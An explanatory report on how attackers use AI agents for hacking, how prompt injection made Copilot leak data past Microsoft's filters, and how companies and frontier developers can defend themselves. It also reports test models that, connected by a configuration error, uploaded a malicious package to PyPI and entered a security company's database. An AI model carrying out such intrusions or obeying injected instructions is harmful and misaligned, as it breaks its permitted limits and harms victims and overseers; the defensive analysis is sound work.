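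GTG-10007, the group from Changsha that included two undergraduates, automated the search for software flaws. Its agents examined security products and network equipment around the clock, identified possible weaknesses, and tested for them on copies in the group's lab. One workflow produced possible zero-days, but Anthropic doesn't say how many worked. In a separate project, the group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

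The group also had 13 agents that collected public documents, including American military material, on a schedule and without supervision. It targeted about 50 organisations, but Anthropic describes far fewer successful thefts. These included the theft of student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. People's work was mostly developing the system, reading its results and taking over for hands-on break-ins at Chinese companies.

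One of the students in the GTG-10007 case already had experience in the security industry. The case is therefore better evidence that AI lets trained beginners do the work of a large research team than that it lets anyone do so.

The fastest of the three operations was a criminal one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case investigated by Mandiant, in which a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of third parties' credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). They fixed their own technical problems and changed network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own systems.

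A criminal could sell or use those credentials, but neither account says how many gave access to anything valuable. The six hours seem to cover the credential theft rather than the original break-in.

| Operation | What AI did | What people did | Clearest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Scouting, much of the break-ins, sorting stolen data | Built the system, chose targets, approved major steps | Scale |
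| GTG-20006 | Rebuilding malware, running servers, collecting mail | Chose targets, refined instructions | Speed |
| GTG-10007 | Searching for flaws, scouting, collecting documents | Built the system, used the results, broke in by hand | Depth of research |
| Credential theft in under six hours | Scanning, stealing credentials, fixing problems | Broke into the first system, wrote instructions | Speed and scale |

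In September 2026, Google said it hadn't yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous series of attacks against real targets. One suspected Chinese group had tried to build such a system with Gemini, Google's AI model, but hadn't succeeded. That statement is now out of date, because by November Google was describing an attack in which an AI framework found and exploited software flaws with no human in the loop, according to Newsroom America. "No human in the loop" may describe only the attack itself, though, and people may still have chosen the goal and decided what to do with the proceeds. Anthropic found that they did so in the cases it investigated, even when agents worked alone for days.

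### Measures that cover many attackers

CrowdStrike found that criminals who had broken into one machine took 29 minutes on average to reach another in 2025, down from 48 minutes in 2024 and 62 in 2023. The average fell by 23% in 2024 and by 40% in 2025.

AI may have contributed to the faster fall, but the average was already dropping before agents did much hacking. A criminal who has bought a valid login can also move quickly without AI. The figure is a good reason for companies to respond faster, but it doesn't measure how much of the problem AI has caused.

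In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) tried to measure AI's role more directly by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each of 13,873 observations from these accounts to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. About 69% of the attackers used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

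This suggests the dramatic cases are still unusual. Most attackers in the study used AI to prepare for an attack, and relatively few used it to make decisions inside a live network. The pattern may partly reflect what Anthropic's systems can detect, and Guru and colleagues included only accounts they had enough detail on.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of this. The scoring also gives the most weight to activities such as moving through a network, so using AI for them raises an account's score by design. The score measures how worrying an account looks and doesn't predict whether its attacks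 will succeed.

The median attacker's account used AI for 16 different techniques in each half of the year, but the mix shifted from developing tools toward work that implied the attacker was already inside a network.

The study also found that attackers' technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of their risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. This fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do more dangerous things. But the correlation may also be low because highly skilled attackers hide their abilities from Anthropic or do the difficult parts elsewhere.

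The 2025 espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers used. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that connected those techniques into a continuous attack. If they are right, the number of techniques an attacker knows will become a less useful measure of the danger.

### How states use Gemini

Google's reports on state use of Gemini show a gradual change. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and had begun deploying malware that used AI while it ran. Yet in February 2026, Google was still describing productivity gains in scouting, deceiving targets and writing malware.

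Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that attackers most commonly use AI as everyone else does, for research and fixing technical problems. Some state groups do more. APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check ways of exploiting them. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to scout a Japanese technology firm. Malware linked to Russia contained AI-written filler code that helped disguise its purpose, such as 32 checks of the daylight-saving setting in one sample.

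The best evidence of novelty in the same report is a zero-day exploit that Google found and believes criminals developed with AI. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have stopped them. Google inferred that AI was involved from the code, which read like a textbook and included an invented severity score. This evidence is persuasive but indirect. The exploit bypassed only the second step of a login, so attackers still needed a victim's username and password.

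### What stronger models can do

Anthropic found malicious cyber operations that used its less capable models, but none that used Mythos or Fable. The documented cases may therefore understate what attackers could do with the best models.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. It treated finding a flaw in a program and exploiting that flaw to take control as separate skills. An attacker needs both.

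Two AI models were better at exploitation than the trend since early 2025 predicted. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. In one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, while no other model tested had completed it.

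Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, so companies may have found more flaws because they searched much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

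An attacker may gain more from getting better at exploiting flaws than at finding them, because software makers regularly publish flaws that many companies haven't yet fixed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the AI model Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks that would take professionals days. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to vulnerable networks, so the tests measure its ability more than its chance of success against a well-defended company.

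Models have also broken into real companies' systems without a malicious operator. Anthropic describes four such incidents during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public software collection, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Test runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so these models can sustain an intrusion without anyone directing it. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercise. The incidents are strong evidence of the models' ability, but they are only weak evidence of what criminals can get safeguarded models to do, because the tests called for hacking and left out the usual safeguards.

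### Why the published cases may mislead

AI developers choose which operations to disclose, so the public record includes agents breaking into dozens of organisations but may omit many attackers who gave up because the agent kept making mistakes. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published a success rate for all the AI-assisted operations it detected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the well-known cases are early signs of a trend or rare exceptions.

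Commercial interests also affect how companies present the evidence. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) both announced the company's November findings and promoted its AI security product. Anthropic's reports can also serve as advertising, because a model that can break into government agencies sounds impressive. But they also show criminals and spies getting past its safeguards, which reflects poorly on the company. The commercial motive is a better reason to doubt sweeping claims about the future than to doubt the details of individual cases.

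Criminals also exaggerate what they have built. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a private AI built to produce malware. Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Counting advertisements for "criminal AI" would therefore overstate how many models criminals have built.

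Other attackers are missing from the record. Google suspects a Chinese group of running openly published models inside victims' cloud systems, where no AI company can monitor the requests. The most careful attackers have the strongest reasons to do this. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, says we can assume that all threat actors now use AI and have benefited from it. That assumption is reasonable for planning a defence, but it doesn't measure how much attackers have benefited.

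How attackers get in has changed less than how they work once inside. The entry methods Anthropic saw include stolen credentials, unpatched equipment, exposed services and deceptive messages. Most of the break-ins by the ShinyHunters affiliates began with compromised credentials, though there is no reliable figure for AI-assisted attacks in general. After attackers log in, AI helps them understand an unfamiliar system and find what is worth stealing.

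### Which gaps with states have narrowed

AI has narrowed the gap between smaller attackers and states most in labour. One criminal or hacktivist can now scout targets, write code and sort stolen data on a scale that used to require a team. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that both criminals and state groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale their attacks. "Reach" is a fair word, because a smaller attacker can now approach as many organisations as a state can, but without a state's other advantages.

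Cheaper labour also makes smaller companies worth attacking. A thief motivated by money will attack when the expected proceeds exceed the cost. Suppose an online retailer's records would bring in $2,000 and an attack has a 10% chance of success. The expected proceeds are $200, which wouldn't cover $1,000 of a hacker's time but would cover $50 for an AI agent. These figures are invented, but they show how AI could increase attacks on ordinary firms without making any single attack more sophisticated.

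The gap in tools between criminals and states has narrowed too. Criminals can download attack frameworks that do much of what the 2025 espionage group's custom system did, and AI can help them write the rest. But states can use AI too. If AI makes a criminal and a spy agency each five times as productive, the criminal becomes much more dangerous but is no closer to matching the agency.

Spy agencies may still be able to wait longer than criminals. An agent can run for months, but a criminal eventually needs income, while a spy agency can pay people to watch a network for years. The group behind the 2025 campaign apparently passed its access to other teams for longer operations, which a lone criminal would struggle to do. Anthropic also found that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so more agents don't necessarily cause more damage.

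AI may help attackers least when an operation depends on people in particular places. It could make an impostor's job application more convincing, but it can't offer an employee protection from prosecution or put pressure on their family abroad. It also can't physically enter a guarded data centre and copy a drive. Unlike most criminals, a state can send someone to do that.

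## What should a company that uses AI do differently?

A company that uses AI should assume that someone will eventually steal one of its keys or trick one of its AI agents, and should limit in advance the damage either could cause. A state is unlikely to use its full capabilities against the company, but AI agents have made it cheaper for criminals to attack even small firms.

Many of the defences predate AI. In an open letter to business leaders, UK ministers wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. They recommend Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections, and say that certified organisations are significantly less likely to suffer a damaging incident. This may be partly because careful organisations are more likely to get certified.

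Guidance specific to AI is less settled. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a Cyber AI Profile for NIST, the US standards agency, that covers protecting AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attackers who use it. Comments closed in January 2026, and the agency was still reviewing them in mid-November. It had by then retitled the profile's page *Cyber SI Profile*, with SI standing for "super intelligence". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August, to serve until formal guidance is ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

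There is little evidence on how many companies follow any of this. In 2026 the FCA, which regulates British financial firms, asked firms how they were preparing for AI models that can hack. The firms reported weaknesses in basics such as controlling access and knowing which systems depend on which. The FCA published no percentages, and banks usually have far bigger security teams than shops do.

### AI keys that expire quickly and open little

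For the online retailer, AI keys are the best place to start, because restricting them takes little work and criminals already steal them in bulk.

An ordinary API key works until someone cancels it. Some services instead let a company's server prove its identity and receive a temporary credential that expires after, say, an hour. Read and McCarthy followed thieves who tested one stolen key almost at once but waited four days before using it heavily. A one-hour credential would have expired by then. Expiry helps much less if the attacker still controls the server, because the attacker can use it to request another credential.

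If its vendor doesn't offer temporary credentials, the retailer can give each program its own key. Where the vendor allows it, the retailer can restrict that key to one model, to requests from its own servers' addresses, and to a maximum daily spend. Suppose the support agent normally costs $100 a day and the retailer sets a hard limit of $300. A thief could then add at most $200 a day to the bill, whereas some of Mandiant's clients lost more than $100,000 in a day. But the agent would stop answering customers once spending reached the limit.

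A thief's few test calls are easy to miss among the agent's own, but a request from an unfamiliar address or for a model the agent never uses stands out. The retailer should also get an alert whenever anyone creates a new key, because some thieves have used an employee's cloud login to create their own.

The NCSC also suggests keeping keys out of an agent's reach, as Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. A separate program, called a proxy, adds the key to each request after the request leaves the agent. A tricked agent then can't reveal the key, but it may still misuse the service the key opens.

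### Limits on what an agent can read, send and run

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), CISA, the NSA, the NCSC and agencies from three other countries describe a hypothetical agent with too much access. A company lets the agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

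The retailer can avoid this by enforcing limits outside the model. When a customer logs in and writes a message, ordinary software can take the customer number from the login and give the agent only that customer's record. A hidden instruction to list other people's addresses then fails, however it is worded, because the agent can't open any other record. Telling the agent not to open other records would be much weaker protection. The limit depends on identifying the customer properly, and the sender's address on an email isn't enough, because attackers can fake it.

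The same approach works for sending messages and running code. The retailer can limit the software to sending replies to the address on file, and a support agent doesn't need to run code. The retailer's programmers may use coding agents that do, and the NCSC advises running these in a sandbox that blocks all network connections except approved ones. It also wants companies to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access and its connection to the model. If the retailer shut off its support agent, it would need people ready to answer customers.

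Human approval is useful for actions that are hard to undo, but it takes time. If the agent proposed 40 refunds a day and each took two minutes to check, staff would spend 80 minutes a day on them. Checking only refunds above $50 would save most of that time, but an attacker could then collect many small refunds, so the retailer would also need to limit the total refunded each day.

The six agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data. Taken literally, this advice rules out the retailer's support agent, which reads customer records. That seems too strict for an agent that can open only the sender's own record, but the advice is good for one that could pay suppliers or manage employees' accounts.

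### How an email could make Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that answers questions by searching an employee's email, files and meetings. In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak private data by sending the employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), an account of the flaw. While helping with something else, Copilot could read the email, treat part of it as instructions, find private data and include it in a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it and knew of no attack on customers.

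The attack worked because an outsider could put text where Copilot would read it, Copilot could open the employee's private material, and Copilot's answer could trigger an outgoing request. If any one of these had been missing, the email might have produced a strange answer but couldn't have leaked the data. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions and a control on links, but the researchers got past both.

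Similar flaws have since appeared. In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis described one that required an employee to click once on a link to a genuine Microsoft address (Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026)). Copilot could then search anything the employee was allowed to see, including security codes in email, which effectively gave the attacker the employee's access without logging in. Advice to check where a link leads would hardly have helped. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) records another Copilot flaw, also found by Varonis, that Microsoft fixed in August.

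Severity scores for these flaws vary too much to be a good guide to urgency. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft scored the June flaw only 6.5 but labelled it critical, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

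A company can't fix the flaws in Copilot itself, but it can limit the data Copilot can reach. If every employee can open the salary folder, an attacker who manipulates any employee's assistant can read it too. Tightening file permissions is tedious, but it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws and stolen logins.

A company can miss these leaks if it monitors only its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes Shadowleak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request carrying the stolen data came from the AI service's computers, so the employer's logs might not have recorded it. Before connecting an assistant to company mail, a buyer should ask whether the vendor supplies logs of what the assistant read and where it sent data.

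### Keeping outsiders' text away from private data

The NCSC's David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between two programmers. Under this rule, an assistant that reads email from strangers should have no access to tools the company wouldn't give a stranger.

The retailer could apply this by splitting its agent in two. One model reads the customer's message but has no tools, and can only fill in a short form with an order number and a topic from a fixed list. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to that customer and fetches it. A second model writes the reply from the form and the order, without seeing the original message. A malicious customer could still make the first model choose the wrong topic, but that would only produce an unhelpful answer.

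The separation makes the retailer's system work somewhat less well, because the second model misses details that didn't fit the form. It is also hard to apply to office assistants, which are useful mainly because they combine everything an employee can see. A company could keep outside email out of the assistant's searches, or let the assistant read it but block outgoing requests, but either choice would make the product less useful. David C thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

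Many vendors sell filters that look for injected instructions. These stop careless attempts, but an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. If a filter caught 99% of attempts and each new wording were an independent try, an attacker who tried 100 wordings would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. David C warns companies about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He suggests logging failed tool calls, because an attacker usually has to refine an attack and the early failures may reveal it.

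### Checks on AI vendors and their suppliers

A small customer can't inspect its AI vendor, but it can ask which other companies will handle its messages and how long each will keep them. Some of the firms the FCA spoke to also ask suppliers whether they use AI to look for flaws in their own products, how they tell customers about those flaws, and how quickly they can fix them. A customer should prefer vendors that can answer these questions.

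Fireworks had agreed not to keep Notion's data, yet thieves stole some of it anyway. A contract may help a company recover money after a theft, but a supplier is certain not to lose data only if it never receives it. The retailer's software could replace names and addresses with placeholders before sending a message to the model, then put them back in the reply. This works well for fixed fields, and less well when customers type personal details into the message itself.

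The retailer should also keep a list of every outside service connected to its systems, what each one can access and how to disconnect it. When thieves stole tokens from the chat agent Drift in 2025, its customers had to find and replace every credential they had given it. A company with a current list could do that in an afternoon.

The agencies recommend an approved list of software components and versions. Waiting a few days before installing routine updates gives other people time to discover tampering. PyPI blocked the malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, so a two-day wait would have avoided them. But the same wait would delay a genuine security fix.

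### Sign-in that resists phishing

Phishing means tricking people into handing over credentials, often through a fake login page. A code sent to the employee's phone doesn't stop this, because the employee may type the code into the fake page too. With a passkey or physical security key, the employee's device signs a challenge from the website using a secret that never leaves the device. The signature is tied to the site's address, so a lookalike site gets nothing that works on the real one.

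This would defeat the lookalike helpdesk sites that groups such as Luna Moth register, if those sites are meant to collect passwords. It wouldn't stop malware on a laptop from copying the token that keeps an employee logged in, and it wouldn't protect API keys.

Someone who uses a passkey correctly can still let an attacker in through a genuine login page. Anthropic found that the Russian espionage group it calls GTG-20006 relied mainly on one such method, device-code phishing. Some services let people log in on a television or similar device by entering a short code on another device. The attacker starts such a login, sends the victim the code, and persuades them to enter it on the real site. A company can block this attack by turning off device-code login for everyone who doesn't need it.

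GTG-20006 also automatically registered its own devices in victims' systems to keep its access. Alerting employees whenever someone adds a device to their account costs almost nothing. The helpdesk also needs a rule for login resets, because a caller who persuades staff to reset an employee's login doesn't have to defeat the passkey.

### Detecting behaviour as well as known malware

Traditional antivirus software recognises malware by its signature, a description of a known file, so it offers little protection when attackers keep rebuilding their programs, as GTG-20006 did. Some of the group's programs also froze security updates on the victim's computer, so new signatures never arrived. Signature checks are still worth having because they are cheap and many criminals reuse old malware, but a company can't rely on them alone.

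Behavioural detection looks for unusual actions, whichever program or login is used. If a member of the retailer's support staff normally opens 60 customer records a day and one evening opens 5,000, something is probably wrong even though the login is valid. A thief can avoid an alert by copying only a few dozen extra records a day, but copying the whole database would then take months.

The main drawback of monitoring accounts is false alarms. If the retailer monitors 300 accounts and each causes one false alarm every 100 days, someone has to investigate three a day, or about 1,100 a year, to find perhaps one real intrusion. A company this size would probably have to pay an outside service to do it. The retailer can also plant a few decoy credentials, as the Dragos researchers did in their prompts. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy, so an alarm from one is nearly always worth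 investigating.

Alarms are also of little use if nobody acts on them quickly. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a stolen token to full control of a cloud system in about three hours. An alarm raised at six on Friday evening might go unanswered for 63 hours, until someone arrives on Monday morning. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) advises companies to contain malicious activity as well as detect it. The retailer could use software that automatically suspends an account when it starts exporting records in bulk. This will occasionally lock out an employee preparing a legitimate report, but that does far less harm than the theft of the whole customer table.

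### The patching trade-off

AI is finding flaws faster than many companies can fix them. Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Some of this work is done through programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave software makers early access to restricted models so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*). In August the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined others in an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). These companies sell AI and security products, but the number of patches supports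 their warning.

Early access protects a customer only after the customer installs the patch. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new software to find the flaw. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, cites a Google report of attackers now using AI agents for this. A company that waits to install a patch is therefore in more danger after its release than before.

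But hurried patches can break things. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security, a company that tests clients' defences by attacking them, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe outages in November 2026 that hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, among others. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

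The NSA outage is the clearest case of a patch causing disruption. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after patching. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance. Microsoft partly blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it began installing in the summer, but didn't say whether the fix was for security. The other outages are weaker evidence, so hurried patching is one cause of disruption but doesn't explain all the outages.

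A company can compare the two risks with rough numbers. Waiting to test a patch makes sense if:

days of delay × daily chance of a break-in × cost of a break-in < reduction in the chance of an outage × cost of an outage

Suppose a break-in would cost the retailer $500,000 and an outage $20,000, and testing a patch for two days would cut the chance of an outage from 5% to 1%. Testing then saves $800 on average. If the flaw is in an office program and the daily chance of a break-in through it is 0.01%, waiting two days costs an average of $100, so the retailer should test first. If the flaw is in the web shop and the daily chance is 2% because criminals are already exploiting it, waiting costs an average of $20,000, so the retailer should patch at once. These numbers are invented, but the best choice changes only when the daily chance reaches 0.08%, so a rough estimate is often good enough.

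Most flaws don't need this urgency. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026. Attackers were known to have used 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. The true share is higher because some attacks go undetected. Firms told the FCA that AI models can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a low severity score isn't enough reason to ignore a flaw in an exposed system. Known use in attacks and exposure to the internet are better reasons to fix a flaw quickly than its severity score.

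An earlier NCSC guide, described by The Stack, suggested updating internet-facing software within five days and other programs within a week. Five days now looks too long for a flaw that criminals are already using, but the guide's advice to test updates and install them in phases is still good. To reduce the risk of an outage without waiting for days, the retailer could patch one web server, watch it for an hour and then patch the rest, with a recent backup in case it has to undo the update.

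### The controls applied to the retailer

| Control | Attacker it mainly stops | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI keys with spending limits | Key thieves and resellers | A day or two of setup; the agent stops if a thief reaches the limit |
| One customer record at a time; limits on refunds | Someone posing as a customer who uses prompt injection | Some weeks of programming; staff time for approvals |
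| Outsiders' text kept apart from private data | Someone who sends hidden instructions | Less detailed replies and a less useful office assistant |
| Less data sent to vendors; a list of connections | Thieves who break into a supplier | Some programming and regular upkeep |
| Passkeys, with device-code login turned off | Criminals who phish for logins | Setup, and help for staff who lose a device |
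| Behavioural alerts and automatic suspension | Intruders with valid logins or new malware | A monitoring fee and false alarms |
| Urgent patches for the web shop, phased elsewhere | Criminals who scan for known flaws | Occasional outages and out-of-hours work |

The retailer can do this in stages. In the first week it could limit its AI keys, give passkeys to the few people who administer its systems, and turn on automatic updates for laptops. Restricting the agent takes longer, and until that's done the retailer should switch off the agent's ability to issue refunds or search the customer table.

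## What would it take to keep a state out of an AI developer?

To keep out a determined state, a frontier developer would have to take its most valuable models off the internet, rebuild parts of its data centres, accept slower research and probably get help from its government. These steps would be in addition to the access controls and fast patching that protect an ordinary company.

### RAND's five security levels

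RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level includes everything in the levels below it and should stop attackers of the same-numbered grade, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures that mark the step | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, regular updates, access logs | Not specified |
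| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, outside testing | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people | Two |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outbound data | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers | Eight |

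A developer can meet much of SL1 by using modern software and a large cloud provider. RAND advises developers at this stage to buy established security products, because home-made ones are more likely to add weaknesses than remove them. SL2 mostly requires applying ordinary security measures everywhere. The developer encrypts the weights whenever it transfers them and tracks every copy. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a developer at that level.

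At SL3, the developer has to assume that an attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's login or a zero-day. It therefore reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. Normally, a researcher who can open the weights file can also copy it. With a hardened interface, the researcher instead sends a request, such as a list of 500 test questions. A small, heavily checked program runs the model and returns only the answers. RAND also wants the developer to monitor its whole supply chain at SL3, including the air conditioners.

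At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most important points, because a state may have zero-days for either. An intruder who controls a server can read the decrypted weights in its memory while the model runs. Confidential computing runs the model in a protected part of the chip that even the server's administrator can't read. The chip receives the decryption key only after proving that it is running the approved version of the software. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this as the next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production use.

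SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave. An intruder who takes over a server can switch off a limit set in software, but not one built into a separate device. At 10 megabits per second, an uncompressed model with a trillion weights would take more than 18 days to copy. Some of the experts thought this measure was extremely useful and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, while others thought it was ineffective and very disruptive.

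The extra layers matter because a state will probably get through some of them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has an 80% chance of getting past any one layer. The attacker would then get through two layers 64% of the time, four layers 41% and eight layers 17%. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls three of the eight, an attacker who steals it gets past all three at once, so the eight layers effectively count as six.

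Strong protection in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. However well a developer protects the main copy of its model's weights, a state could still steal them from a forgotten copy on a badly protected server or through an employee who can carry out a drive.

### Why SL5 needs years and a government

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND left out measures that would need new science or might not work at all, so the obstacles are mainly engineering, construction and people.

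Some of the equipment isn't for sale. Banks keep their cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. RAND wants developers to have a similar device that runs a model without revealing its weights. It would be far larger and more complicated, because a frontier model takes up terabytes and a key takes up at most a few thousand bytes.

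A developer would also have to redesign its buildings. SL5 requires a network with no outside connection, guards who watch everyone entering, and protection equivalent to that required for the US government's most sensitive intelligence. Staff couldn't connect an outside device to repair a fault, even one that had stopped important work.

Governments can help with things a company can't do alone, such as searching intelligence files to find out whether a job candidate works for a foreign service. Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council, wants the US government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, according to Mehta.

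Even with all these measures, RAND claims less for SL5 than for the lower levels. It defines SL1 to SL4 as protection that can "likely" stop the matching attacker, but SL5 as protection that could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most top-priority operations. Its experts disagreed most about the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which some insisted on and others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

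Because of that disagreement, the levels are useful as a rough guide to what to build next, but they don't reliably predict what will happen in an attack. The benchmarks also date from before AI agents became good at hacking. If a small group can now do what used to take a syndicate, measures that would have stopped most OC3 attacks in 2024 may stop fewer today.

### Why isolation works less well for ideas

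Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights in 2026. They list 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the measures for protecting weights. Most of the new vectors exploit the fact that people can see, remember and discuss ideas. For example, attackers can draw an insight out of someone in conversation, read a screen over a researcher's shoulder or learn from former employees.

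A limit on outbound data would delay the theft of a terabyte file by weeks, but it would not protect an idea that fits in a paragraph. The main defence for ideas is therefore compartmentalisation, or dividing research so that each person knows only part of it. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it. At ISL3, the compartments are formal, with labelled documents, separate authorisation lists, and a ban on personal devices and removable drives. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, so even a spy hired by the developer should reach only one area of research. At ISL5, nobody who works in one top compartment may work in another.

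ISL5 bars people from working across top compartments, which directly conflicts with AI researchers' frequent need to combine ideas from several areas. If ten teams were all top compartments, nobody could work across any of the 45 possible pairs. The developer might protect each insight well but have fewer insights as a result.

AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show one team's secret method to a member of another team who asks for help. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban AI coding assistants that don't run locally, a serious restriction for companies whose models now write most of their code.

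The higher levels also intrude on employees' lives. ISL4 includes strict rules on international travel, a duty to report relationships, and screening when people leave secure workspaces. ISL5 adds a ban on remote work and suggests living quarters on site. Experts from intelligence mostly considered measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms essential against states, while some from ordinary cyber security doubted they were worth the cost. Each group knew its own type of attacker best, which helps explain the disagreement.

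A developer could protect its two assets at different levels, with its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, if it thought spies were more likely to target the weights. This would be much less burdensome than level 4 for both, but would leave the developer vulnerable to a state that preferred to recruit a researcher.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Two people who knew the results disclosed the ratings, according to Georgakopoulos (2026) in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully" at SL3.

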